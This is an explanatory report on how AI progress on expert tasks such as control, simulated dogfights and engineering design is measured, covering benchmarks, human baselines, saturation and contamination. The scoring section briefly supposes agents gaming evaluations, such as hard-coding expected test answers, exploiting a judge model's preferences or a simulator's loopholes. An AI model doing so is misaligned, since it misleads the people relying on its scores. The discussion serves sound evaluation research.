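# Measuring the Pace of AI Progress on Specialised Expert Tasks

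## What is measured, and for which kinds of AI system

The pace of AI progress on expert tasks is how quickly AI systems improve at work that normally takes a trained specialist, such as flying a fighter aircraft, setting up the controls of a chemical plant or designing a mechanical part. Researchers measure it by giving successive AI systems the same tasks, scoring the results, and comparing the scores with one another and with those of human experts. Companies and governments use these measurements to decide how far to rely on a system and what safeguards it needs.

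An expert task requires trained people, has a standard of success that practitioners recognise, and has consequences if done wrong. Designing a feedback controller, a rule that turns sensor readings into commands for a heater, valve or motor, meets all three conditions. *Large Language Models for Control* (2025) says that even for a simple process, engineers must choose or identify a model of the process, write down objectives and constraints, tune the controller, and check how it copes with disturbances. They typically have to repeat this work when equipment ages or a new sensor is installed. The controller succeeds if the process stays within its limits, and a process that leaves them can spoil a batch or hurt somebody. An exam question about control theory does not meet the third condition, because a wrong answer only loses marks.

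### Specialist systems and general-purpose models

A specialist system is an AI system trained for one task or a narrow family of tasks. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) describes one that beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights.

Many specialist systems come from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error against a numerical reward. Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026), in *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, set out the loop for problems such as reducing the drag on a cylinder in a stream. At each step the controller receives an observation (a few sensor readings), chooses an action, and gets back a reward that measures how well it is doing. Training adjusts the rule for choosing actions, known as the policy and written π, to make the expected total reward as large as possible:

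$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, T is the length of the attempt, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. The policy is usually a neural network, and training it takes a very large number of attempts, so training mostly happens in a simulator, a program that computes how the aircraft, fluid or robot would respond. Crashing a simulated aircraft does no damage, but the simulator only approximates the physics, and a system that does well there may do worse on real equipment.

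A general-purpose model is a large model trained on broad data and used for many tasks, often by having it write and run code. It needs an agent harness to act on anything. *ControlHarbor* (Wei, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness as software that calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools and records what it does. A harness may also limit how much time or computing the model can use. Any score therefore reflects both the model and the harness. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev) tested two models in three harnesses on 50 programming tasks. Switching harness changed a model's pass rate by no more than 8 percentage points, but it changed the number of tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per solved task by a factor of up to 40.

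Researchers applied general-purpose models to physical tasks in stages. In 2022, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), they used language models to choose among ready-made robot skills. Later models wrote the robot's programs, and in 2026 researchers also began using coding agents from software engineering. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) distinguishes agents that write control code from agents that train a policy and then use it. An agent can also control the robot directly throughout the task. In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), Jia, Lin and colleagues had an agent control a physical robot with no training for the task, and it succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight task configurations.

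Whether coding agents or reinforcement learning does better depends on the task. Garnier and colleagues gave coding agents the same simulators, rewards and simulation budget as reinforcement learning, and the agents' controllers matched or beat the best trained policy on 10 of 13 flow-control problems. Wei and colleagues' results with simulated walking robots were more mixed. On a humanoid, agents with an hour to work reached the required speed and at least 90% of the specialist's reward in three of nine sessions. When the test added shoves of 100 newtons, a specialist that had trained on disturbances passed 95% of the runs, compared with 67.5% for the best controller from an agent.

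The line between specialist and general-purpose systems is not sharp, because the agents in these studies produce narrow programs that each do one job. The two kinds differ in how they improve. Improving a specialist takes another training run on its one task, whereas a new general-purpose model can change scores on many tasks in the week it comes out. Policy also treats them differently. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 30 nations support, deals with general-purpose AI. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* explains this term as models and systems that can perform a wide range of tasks in different contexts. A system that can only fly a simulated F-16 falls outside that description.

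### From a task to a planning decision

Measuring the pace of progress starts with a task, then requires a human baseline, a score, a scale and a trend, and ends with a planning decision. These steps are easiest to follow in an invented example.

One example task is to write a program that keeps a tank of water at 60 °C by setting a heater's power every second. Cold water flows in at a changing rate, and the thermometer lags. The program is tested in 100 simulated runs with different inflows, and a run succeeds if the water stays within one degree of the target for a simulated hour. The test also has a hard check, a safety requirement the program must meet to earn any credit. If the water passes 80 °C in any run, the program scores zero for the whole test. The fixed runs and scoring rule make this a very small benchmark, on which anyone can compare AI systems. The simulator acts as the verifier,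 since it checks the result without a human judge. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes automated benchmarks as a common measurement instrument that is particularly useful where time, expertise or resources are short.

The controller's designer must not see the 100 runs in advance. Wei and colleagues let their agents practise on five visible runs, then graded the controllers on other runs, 40 of them in the walking tasks. Of the 115 sessions that failed, 42 had reached the pass mark on the practice runs.

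The next step is to set the human baseline. Suppose that ten process engineers get the same simulator, instructions and tools as the AI, and that the median engineer's controller succeeds in 92 runs. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for comparing AI with general human abilities, also proposes testing people and AI under the same conditions. Its proposed baseline is a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which would not work for the tank because most adults have never tuned a controller. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of research judgement, is closer to what an expert task needs. Its developers recruited 24 people with directly relevant research experience, had at least two of them attempt each task, and used the best attempt as the baseline. Using the best engineer instead of the median one for the tank might raise the baseline from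 92 successful runs to 97.

If an AI system takes the test and succeeds in 32 runs, its score is 32, with some sampling error. Even a perfect score would have some. If a controller succeeds in all n runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), with 95% confidence. This limit is 7.2% for the 40 runs in the walking tasks and about 3% for the tank's 100 runs, and a 3% failure rate is high for a tank that runs all year.

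A score of 32 is hard to interpret without reference points. *TasteVal* has a naive baseline for every task, a deliberately weak submission that any serious attempt should beat. Suppose that the baseline here leaves the heater at constant power and succeeds in 12 runs. If the naive result is set to 0 and the median engineer's score of 92 is set to 1, the AI system scores (32 − 12) / (92 − 12) = 0.25.

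A year later, another system succeeds in 52 runs and scores 0.5. This is the new frontier, the best result from any system released up to that date. The trend tracks the frontier rather than any one company's product. Two results are not enough to determine the shape of the curve. The frontier would reach the median engineer's level in two more years if it gained 0.25 every year, but in one year if it doubled every year.

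The planning decision depends on that difference. The plant's owner wants to know when AI-written controllers could run without an engineer checking them. A regulator wants to know when to require independent tests, and a rule that takes 18 months to write would be in time under one forecast but late under the other. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) identifies a similar audience of developers and regulators who must decide whether a system is safe to deploy, and adopters who want to know whether it can automate a particular task.

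The tank has a real counterpart in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025), where a language model set the power of two heaters on a laboratory kit to hold a target average temperature under lasting, asymmetric disturbances. The system tests each proposed move in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the equipment. A checking component sends back any move that breaks a limit, with the reasons, and if the model finds no valid move in time, a cautious fallback rule or a human operator takes over. The model performed about as well as a PID controller, the standard industrial method, which reacts to the current error, its running total and its rate of change. The experiment provides the task and the score, but it did not compare the model with engineers at work, and a single experiment cannot show a trend.

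The chain can also break because the systems get too good for the test. Suppose the five best systems all succeed in 98 or 99 of the tank's 100 runs. The benchmark then no longer separates them, which is called saturation. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated only if the top systems are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error to get R, then compute an index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. The tank's index is about 0.97, and they class anything from 0.9 up as very high.

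Systems can reach the human baseline without saturating a benchmark. Systems scoring 92 and 99 are both at or above the median engineer, but a large enough test can still tell them apart. If the top five were all stuck around 40, Akhtar and colleagues would call it stagnation, because much higher scores would still be possible. They found saturation in nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks they examined. Saturation makes the pace of progress hard to track, because the curve flattens whether or not the systems have stopped improving. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) points out that evaluations help to identify systems that may need stronger safeguards, and that the time and cost of building and checking new tasks make it hard for benchmarks to keep up with the models.

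### Level and rate

A system's level of ability is how well it does at a given date, and its rate is how fast that level changes. In the second year of the tank example, the frontier's level is 0.5, up 0.25 from a year earlier. A PID controller unchanged for a decade may have a much higher level but a rate of zero.

Looking only at the level of performance can easily mislead people. An owner who tested the first system, at 0.25, would rightly have refused to install it, but should not have concluded that AI was no good at tanks and could be ignored for five years. Something similar has happened with robot arms. Wei and colleagues report that on RoboDojo, a benchmark of robotic manipulation, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had an average success rate of 27.6% in simulation, and its successor Fable 5.2 reached 64.9%. A system that fails about a third of the time is not ready for a production line,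 but a gain of 37 points from one version to the next is a good reason to test the following version promptly.

Measurement errors also affect the level and the rate differently. If the best engineer is the tank's baseline, the readings fall from 0.25 and 0.5 to about 0.24 and 0.47. The level still doubles in a year, because an error that scales every reading by the same factor cancels out of the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found this pattern in real data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR rates them by time horizon, the length of task (in human expert time) that a system should complete half the time. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the spread between people, moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. One possible bias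 remains untested. If stronger experts worked on the harder tasks, the error would grow with difficulty and the rate would be wrong too. Forecasting when a system will reach expert level requires both quantities, so a forecast that starts from the wrong level will be wrong even if the rate is reliable.

Fast progress on one kind of task is weak evidence of how well models do on another. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements in November. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

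### Why combat, control and engineering design

Much of the best evidence on pace comes from software. The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* are mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) that most benchmarks so far cover fairly narrow work such as fixing bugs, solving maths problems and writing reports, and it names physical industries as an area worth tracking. Simulated combat, physical control and engineering design extend measurement to physical industries and can still be scored automatically. A simulator can run a dogfight, a walking robot or a load test on a bracket thousands of times, give each run a numerical score, and apply the same scoring rule to specialist systems and general-purpose models.

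These fields also have recognised professionals who can be tested on the same simulator, but researchers do not always test them. Garnier et al. and Wei et al. both compare coding agents with trained policies. A match in these studies means that an agent performs as well as a trained policy, but it does not show how either would compare with a good control engineer.

These skills are also consequential, since they are used to fly weapons, keep chemical plants within their limits and decide whether a part will hold. Vyas and Mercangöz observe that rare faults are especially hard for human operators, who have little experience of them and must act quickly amid many alarms. Operators would most like an AI system's help with these faults, but its score in normal running may be a poor guide to how well it handles them. In the tests by Wei and colleagues, all three agent-written controllers that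 matched the specialist on the simulated humanoid failed once its motors lost 20% of their strength.

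## How the tasks are chosen

Wei and colleagues found the weakness in the agents' walking controllers only because they chose to test weakened motors. Every benchmark depends on choices like this. Some developers pick the work worth the most money, some sample occupations, and others start from a question they want to answer. A few choose tasks by the harm a successful AI could do, or use tasks that already have a simulator.

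### By economic value

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, launched the GDPx benchmark at the start of November 2026. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) predict that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few sectors where the strongest models earn back their high price, so they think selecting tasks by each sector's share of the economy is a mistake. Their eleven domains are chip design, hardware design, materials science, biology, software engineering, cybersecurity, finance, law, quantitative trading, AI alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) and recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI). They deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance.

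SemiAnalysis's *GDPx* site lists 206 tasks from 14 specialist data companies, or about 19 tasks per domain. The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score, 19.3%, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). If all the tasks count equally, the frontier went from about 25 solved tasks to about 40. These are small numbers from which to calculate a rate, and if the two results are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from almost zero to 14 percentage points.

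The choice of domains is also a forecast about revenue, and if the forecast is wrong, GDPx will track the wrong work. Safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests, lower some models' scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, so Kan and colleagues also publish a ranking without those three domains. They think either ranking is defensible. Classifiers also make the rate of progress harder to measure, because companies change them. GPT-6.2 Astra has weaker classifiers than GPT-6 Astra, but the model itself refuses some tasks that the older classifiers blocked. Scores can therefore rise or fall without any change in what the models can do.

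### By sampling occupations

OpenAI built GDPval to represent a wider range of office work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. They took each occupation's tasks from O*NET, a US government database of jobs, and had a language model label every task as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. Within each sector they kept the five qualifying occupations with the highest total pay, which gave them 44 occupations that together earn $3 trillion a year.

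Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one task, an audio technician must draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band, showing every microphone, amplifier and monitor, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs. An expert in the occupation compares a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which, and the model's score is the percentage of comparisons it wins or ties. The best model in the first results, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%, and OpenAI's own models had improved roughly linearly over time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reports scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4.

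The series then becomes hard to follow. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported a result on a different version of the test, GDPval-AA, and in October the news site EconoTimes (2026) noted that OpenAI had published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra. The expert time required may be one reason. For the first results, experts made nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, at over an hour per comparison, which comes to about 2,000 hours per model.

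GDPval-AA comes from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, which runs the 220 public tasks with its own harness. It converts paired comparisons into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 100-point lead usually means winning about 64% of the time. In late November the top three models on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* had ratings of 1866, 1857 and 1856, each with a margin of about 26 points either way, so the test could not separate them. The scale sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. Patwardhan and colleagues had suggested replacing the human baseline with stronger models over time, so that scores would never reach a ceiling. The drawback is that the ratings then compare models only with each other and no longer with professionals.

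GDPval also samples less of the economy than its name suggests. Its public tasks cover 208 of the 1,470 tasks (14%) that O*NET lists for these occupations. It excludes manual work and work that depends on proprietary software, extensive unwritten know-how or talking to people. An industrial engineer praised the precise drawings and measurements in its factory redesign tasks, but most of what a pilot or plant operator does would not qualify.

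### By the question to be answered

Epoch AI starts from questions about the future effects of AI and looks for tests that could answer them. Its nine questions are below, with the tests or evidence it discusses for each.

| Question | Tests or evidence |
|---|---|
| Can AI do a whole job, not just narrow tasks? | Writing large software packages from scratch (MirrorCode); real freelance projects (Remote Labor Index); a café that an AI agent owns and runs |
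| Is AI improving where the economic impact will be large? | Tests of cybersecurity and computer use; possibly tests of guiding repairs in a factory |
| Is the gap between leading and trailing models the same in every domain? | Tests outside popular domains such as coding |
| Why do scores on different benchmarks rise together? | The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks |
| Can AI do AI research? | A broad set of tests, which realism and cost make hard to build |
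| Can AI learn during use? | Repeated play of one board game (EBR-bench) |
| How much does longer thinking help? | Experiments that mostly find logarithmic gains at best |
| How far does reinforcement learning generalise? | Puzzles from an undisclosed game; MirrorCode in rare programming languages |
| Can AI have new ideas? | Unsolved mathematics problems (FrontierMath: Open Problems) |

EBR-bench tests whether models can get better at a task through repeated attempts, without further training. If they can, a test before release does not show how capable they may become. Epoch AI needed a task with plenty to learn, so it chose a long, campaign-style board game that the AI plays repeatedly. The main result is whether later games go better than earlier ones. As of August 2026, models were not bad at the game when they started but improved little or not at all with practice, which an average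 score alone would not have shown.

### By risk or available simulators

A developer or government body worried about misuse, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, picks tasks by how much damage success could do. In ExploitGym, for example, agents must turn real software vulnerabilities into working attacks. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 24.9% of the tasks when given two hours for each and 33.7% when given six. OpenAI reduced the model's safeguards for its cybersecurity tests to find out what the model could do if somebody got around them. GDPx leaves the safeguards on, which makes sense for measuring what a paying customer would get. The two approaches could give different rates for the same models.

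The choice of tasks sometimes depends on what can be simulated. The water tank in the previous section makes a convenient benchmark because its physics fits in a few lines of code. A leaking seal or a technician who misreads a gauge is much harder to simulate, so a tester might leave both out even though they cause real accidents. Benchmarks of engineering design, such as Physical-Engineering's Last Exam and Frontier-Eng, have a similar constraint.

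### How the choice biases the rate

Benchmarks over-represent checkable tasks whichever rule the developer follows. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that most benchmarks use self-contained tasks with a clear right answer, whereas people at work depend on one another, change their goals midway and disagree about whether a job was done well. Patwardhan and colleagues tested a less tidy version of GDPval by cutting the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, and GPT-5 did worse.

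On the benchmark described in OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025), GPT-5.2 scored 77% on olympiad problems with short answers but only 25% on research problems that a grader marked against a list of criteria. The research problems may simply be harder, so the gap does not prove that checkability made the difference. There is still good reason to expect checkable work to improve faster, because reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a program that can score a test can also supply that reward. If so, a benchmark made only of checkable tasks will overstate the rate of progress for the whole occupation.

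New benchmarks also tend to start just above what current models can do. Kan and colleagues discuss building tasks that models solve less than 20% of the time, and they count the low scores on GDPx as a strength because they leave room to distinguish future models. But low scores also make growth look dramatic. The rise from 12% to 19.3% can accurately be reported as either a 61% increase in the score or an 8% decrease in the share of failures.

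The shape of the curve matters too. Suppose that a model's ability rises steadily, and that its probability of success p follows the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve. The score then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = k\,p(1-p)$$

where k is a constant. The same improvement in ability adds points 2.4 times as fast at a score of 50% as at 12%, and more than five times as fast at 50% as at 95%. A benchmark that starts at 12% will therefore seem to speed up and then slow down, even if progress is perfectly steady. Lee traces this pattern in MMLU, a general knowledge test. The best score was 43.9% in 2020 and 86.4% by 2023, but it then crept up to 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no honest model could get much above 93%.

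Removing the tasks that a current model can solve causes a subtler bias. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 400 candidate tasks. The tester runs it once, discards the tasks it solves and keeps the other 200, so the model's official score is zero. If the tester ran it again, the same model would solve about 100 of them. A slightly better successor would therefore seem much better, though most of the gain would come from the selection. When OpenAI built its science benchmark, it discarded tasks that its own models solved, and it warned that the results were probably biased against those models relative to others. The same bias would exaggerate the gains of OpenAI's next model.

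Developers also train their models for the domains that people test. Epoch AI calls the extreme case "benchmaxxing", where a developer pursues high scores while its models lag in the abilities that the scores should represent. A company can do this without cheating by buying training data for each popular domain, which would raise all the published scores together and leave other domains behind. Kan and colleagues credit much of the recent improvement in specialised benchmarks to start-ups that build reinforcement learning environments, which are tasks for training models. A domain that gets good tests is therefore likely to get good training tasks at about the same time.

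This can't be the whole explanation. Epoch AI found that models had improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that their developers were unlikely to have trained them on. The models also did nearly as well on MirrorCode in rare programming languages as in common ones. Answers on both tests can be checked, though, and Epoch AI considers it less clear how well training carries over to work that is harder to verify.

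Finally, long tasks are scarce because they are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to establish its human baselines, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. METR's longest tasks took people about 30 hours as of April 2026, and half of GDPval's take four hours or less. When Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, its time horizon was estimated at about 14.5 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate to eight or 20 hours. An apparent acceleration at that point could easily have come from the choice of tasks.

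### Leaked questions and retired tests

A model may also score higher than its ability warrants because its training data contained the test. This is called leakage or contamination, and it can happen by accident when a developer collects text from the web that includes the questions, somebody's solutions or records of an earlier model's attempts.

Private test sets are the main defence against contamination. OpenAI published 160 of the more than 700 questions in its science benchmark and kept the rest private to track the problem. If a model does much better on the public questions than on equally hard private ones, it has probably seen the public ones before. Epoch AI blocks bots from the logs of its test runs, and for FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark, it shows models' work on only ten public questions. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of private material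 in its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, to 40%. However, outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes. Simulated control tasks have an advantage because a tester can generate new disturbances after a model comes out. The model cannot have memorised those particular runs, though it may still remember a good controller for the task.

These defences failed for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model must fix real problems in open-source software and automated tests check the fix. For a long time it was a standard measure of progress in coding. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

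Leakage inflates the measured gains, while faulty tests keep models that haven't seen the solutions below 100%. The distortion is worse when the two flaws combine, because a model that has memorised the original programmer's solution can pass a test that accepts only that solution, while a better programmer fails. Near the top of the scale, the remaining gains may therefore largely reflect memorisation. By July, OpenAI was reporting results on SWE-Bench Pro instead of SWE-bench Verified, with 64.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Subtracting an old SWE-bench Verified score from that figure would not give a rate of progress.

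Index makers also drop tests that have become too easy for models. GPQA consists of science questions written by experts with PhDs. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out in November 2023, compared with 70% for experts, and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, the hardest 198 questions, from its index because it considered the test saturated. One replacement was GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about long documents, on which the best model scored 33.2%. Replacing an easy test with a hard one can lower a model's index score even though the model hasn't changed. Raschka therefore warns in *AA Intelligence Index* that differences between index versions may come from the tests as well as the models.

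Tests can saturate quickly. On ExploitBench, another cybersecurity test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.5% in July, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 100% by early September. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Epoch AI's benchmarking team is fairly relaxed about the problem and discusses how AI can speed up the development of new tests. Replacing tests faster would help people rank current models, but it would also leave more short series of scores that don't join into a longer one.

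### Comparing results years apart

A task set meant to last for years needs a wide range of difficulty from the start. It should include some tasks that old systems can solve and some that systems several generations ahead will still fail. METR's tasks ranged from a few seconds to about 30 hours of human work, which is why METR could compare models as different as GPT-2 and GPT-5. The developer should set the range by how much human work the tasks take, not by removing whatever this year's best model solves. Some tasks must stay private throughout, with enough at each level of difficulty that one lucky success doesn't change the trend.

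The scoring rule and its reference point must also stay the same. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 2 of GDPval-AA in June, it reset the ratings to a human baseline. Version 2.1 anchors them to a DeepSeek model instead, so a rating of 1700 may not mean the same thing in both versions. For the original GDPval, Epoch AI plots wins alone by default, whereas OpenAI usually quotes wins and ties together. Comparing an earlier score from Epoch AI with a later one from OpenAI would therefore show progress that didn't happen. Errors in an answer key are worth correcting, but the tester should then rescore the old results too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* cautions that scores from its earlier safety reports are generally not directly comparable with new ones, because graders and datasets change.

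Test conditions need the same care. EconoTimes reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness but 99.9% with a provider's adapter. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% in July, so the gain was either 55 or 92 points, depending on the setup. Results can also differ when different organisations run the same test. OpenAI reported 30.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol on GDP.pdf, while Artificial Analysis got 28.2%. Artificial Analysis later gave GPT-6 Astra 33.2%, which is 5 points above its own figure for GPT-5.6 Sol but 2.5 above OpenAI's.

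A test that has leaked or saturated has to be replaced. The tester can connect the old series of scores to the new one by running several models, including some that score well below the top, on both tests under the same conditions. This has to be done while the old test still separates models and the older models are still available.

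## How performance is scored against human experts

Once the tasks are settled, the tester still has to decide what counts as success and which people to compare the AI with.

### Four scoring designs

The simplest rule is pass or fail, as in the water tank test, where a controller earns nothing extra for staying within a tenth of a degree of the target instead of one degree. This suits work with a real limit, but it hides near misses, so a system can improve for a year without its score changing. It also rewards doing the minimum needed to pass. For example, a coding agent could write a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers.

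A simulator can instead return a continuous score, such as the average distance from 60 °C, which captures small gains. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research tasks. The agent gets a script that fine-tunes a language model and must make it run as fast as possible without changing its behaviour. The score is the logarithm of the running time, so going from ten minutes to five earns as much as going from two to one. However, the system may optimise only the formula. An average can look excellent even though the tank boiled over once, so some benchmarks add hard checks. If the simulated heater can switch a thousand times a second without wearing out, a good optimiser may well find a controller that switches it that fast.

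Head-to-head contests are useful when nobody can write a formula for good work, or when the job is to beat an opponent, as in a dogfight. But a system can win by exploiting one opponent's habits, which is a particular concern when it faces only one human pilot, as in the AlphaDogfight Trials. If a third party picks the winner, the system can also exploit the judge's preferences. In another RE-Bench task, the agent turns the old language model GPT-2 into a chatbot, and a newer small model, Llama-3 8B, compares the chatbot's answers with those of two other versions of GPT-2. An agent that worked out which style the judge prefers could raise its win rate without making the chatbot more useful.

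Experts can also grade work against a rubric, a written set of criteria or levels. METR did this with five real issues from one of its own code repositories. The maintainers scored a fix 0 if it needed fundamental rework, 0.25 if it needed minor changes before they could merge it, 0.75 if they had only quibbles, and 1 if they could merge it as it was. Graders can notice faults that no automatic test covers, but they are slow and disagree with each other, and a confident explanation may distract them from a mistake.

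To calculate time horizons, METR turns every continuous score into a pass or a fail, with the pass mark set at a human level. In HCAST, its main set of software tasks, the AI must reach the target score that the human experts were given. In RE-Bench, the AI must reach the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

### How METR times human experts

METR hires contractors who work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years' experience on average, and most went to one of the world's top 100 universities. For the first version of the measurement, the contractors and METR staff made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total.

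The contractors work in the same computing environment as the AI agents. METR records the contractors' screens and audio to catch cheating, and pays them bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other contractors. The usual timing adds seconds of overhead, which is too much for tasks that last only a few seconds. METR's staff do those tasks in a web app that stops the clock as soon as they choose an answer.

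The contractors know their field but lack knowledge of the project, which Kwa and colleagues call context. A maintainer, for example, may remember earlier bugs in the same package. On the issues from METR's repository, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes, while the contractor spent 113 minutes and scored only 0.25. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

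Five issues are a very small sample, but the effect is large. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons doubled about every seven months, and at that rate a factor of 5 to 18 equals 16 to 29 months of progress. A company that used contractors' times to estimate when AI could replace its experienced maintainers would get a date that is much too early.

METR combines the successful attempts at a task with the geometric mean:

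$$t_{\text{task}} = \left(t_1 \times t_2 \times \dots \times t_n\right)^{1/n}$$

Completion times are roughly log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve), so a few very slow people would dominate an ordinary average. The geometric mean reduces their influence. If three people take one hour, one hour and eight hours, the geometric mean is two hours, whereas the ordinary average is 3 hours 20 minutes. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicts AI performance better. It doesn't solve the problem of small samples, since a task typically gets only about four human attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

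Leaving out the failures is harder to defend. Of the 558 human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, only 286 succeeded. Kwa and colleagues argue that many of the failures are weak evidence of difficulty, because some contractors lacked the right expertise and the pay scheme encouraged others to guess quickly or give up and move on to another task. In the podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, from AXRP, Rein says it would be nice to include failures. He suggests survival analysis, a method from medical research that would treat somebody who gave up after three hours as needing more than three hours. METR would need more attempts at each task to do this well.

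Counting only successful attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who would have taken longest tend to drop out. The bias is probably worst on long tasks, where often fewer than half the contractors succeed. Kwa and colleagues therefore think they may be underestimating both how capable the models are and how fast they are improving.

For some tasks, METR has no valid human time. Someone completed every task in the original set at least once, but in some cases this was only a staff member working under looser conditions. METR then estimates the time from such trial runs and from similar tasks. It did this for 21 tasks in the first version, and Nguyen and Fithian put the share at 29% in the later set of 228 tasks. The estimates are concentrated among the longest tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more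 have measured human times. The horizons of the strongest models therefore depend largely on estimates, as Cotra (2026), who works at METR, acknowledges in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

### How errors in the human times affect the results

METR's standard analysis treats each task's human time as exact. On 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler published a reanalysis that carried the uncertainty in these times through to the final results. That uncertainty comes from the small number of attempts, the failures and the use of estimated times. The doubling times stayed about the same, but the confidence intervals around the horizons widened by 14%.

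Cotra gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours. Systematic error could make that estimate wrong by a factor of 2.3 either way, so the horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours. Taking failed human attempts into account raised horizons by 28–47%, which would increase the 12-hour estimate to 15–18 hours.

ErnestScribbler couldn't test for bias from stronger people attempting harder tasks. This bias is worth checking because METR's procedure changes with task length. Staff time the shortest tasks, and contractors time the longer ones. The contractors could use AI tools on the eight-hour RE-Bench tasks, but METR threw out HCAST attempts that used forbidden ones. The comparison group therefore changes along the scale, though this doesn't prove that the doubling time is wrong.

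Even accurate human times would be an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks get steadily harder for AI as human time increases, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly changes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### Automatic and holistic grading

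An automatic grader checks whether a program passes its tests, while a holistic grader judges whether somebody could use the work. METR compared the two in a follow-up to its 2025 paper and found that AI systems scored substantially lower under holistic grading.

Maintainers holistically graded AI models' fixes for five issues from METR's repository, one of which METR split in two to make six tasks. OpenAI's o1 averaged 0.875 on one task and 0.85 on another, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.45 and 1.0 on the same two. On the other four, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o all scored zero, except that GPT-4o averaged 0.02 on one. These models are now old, and METR did not also grade the fixes automatically.

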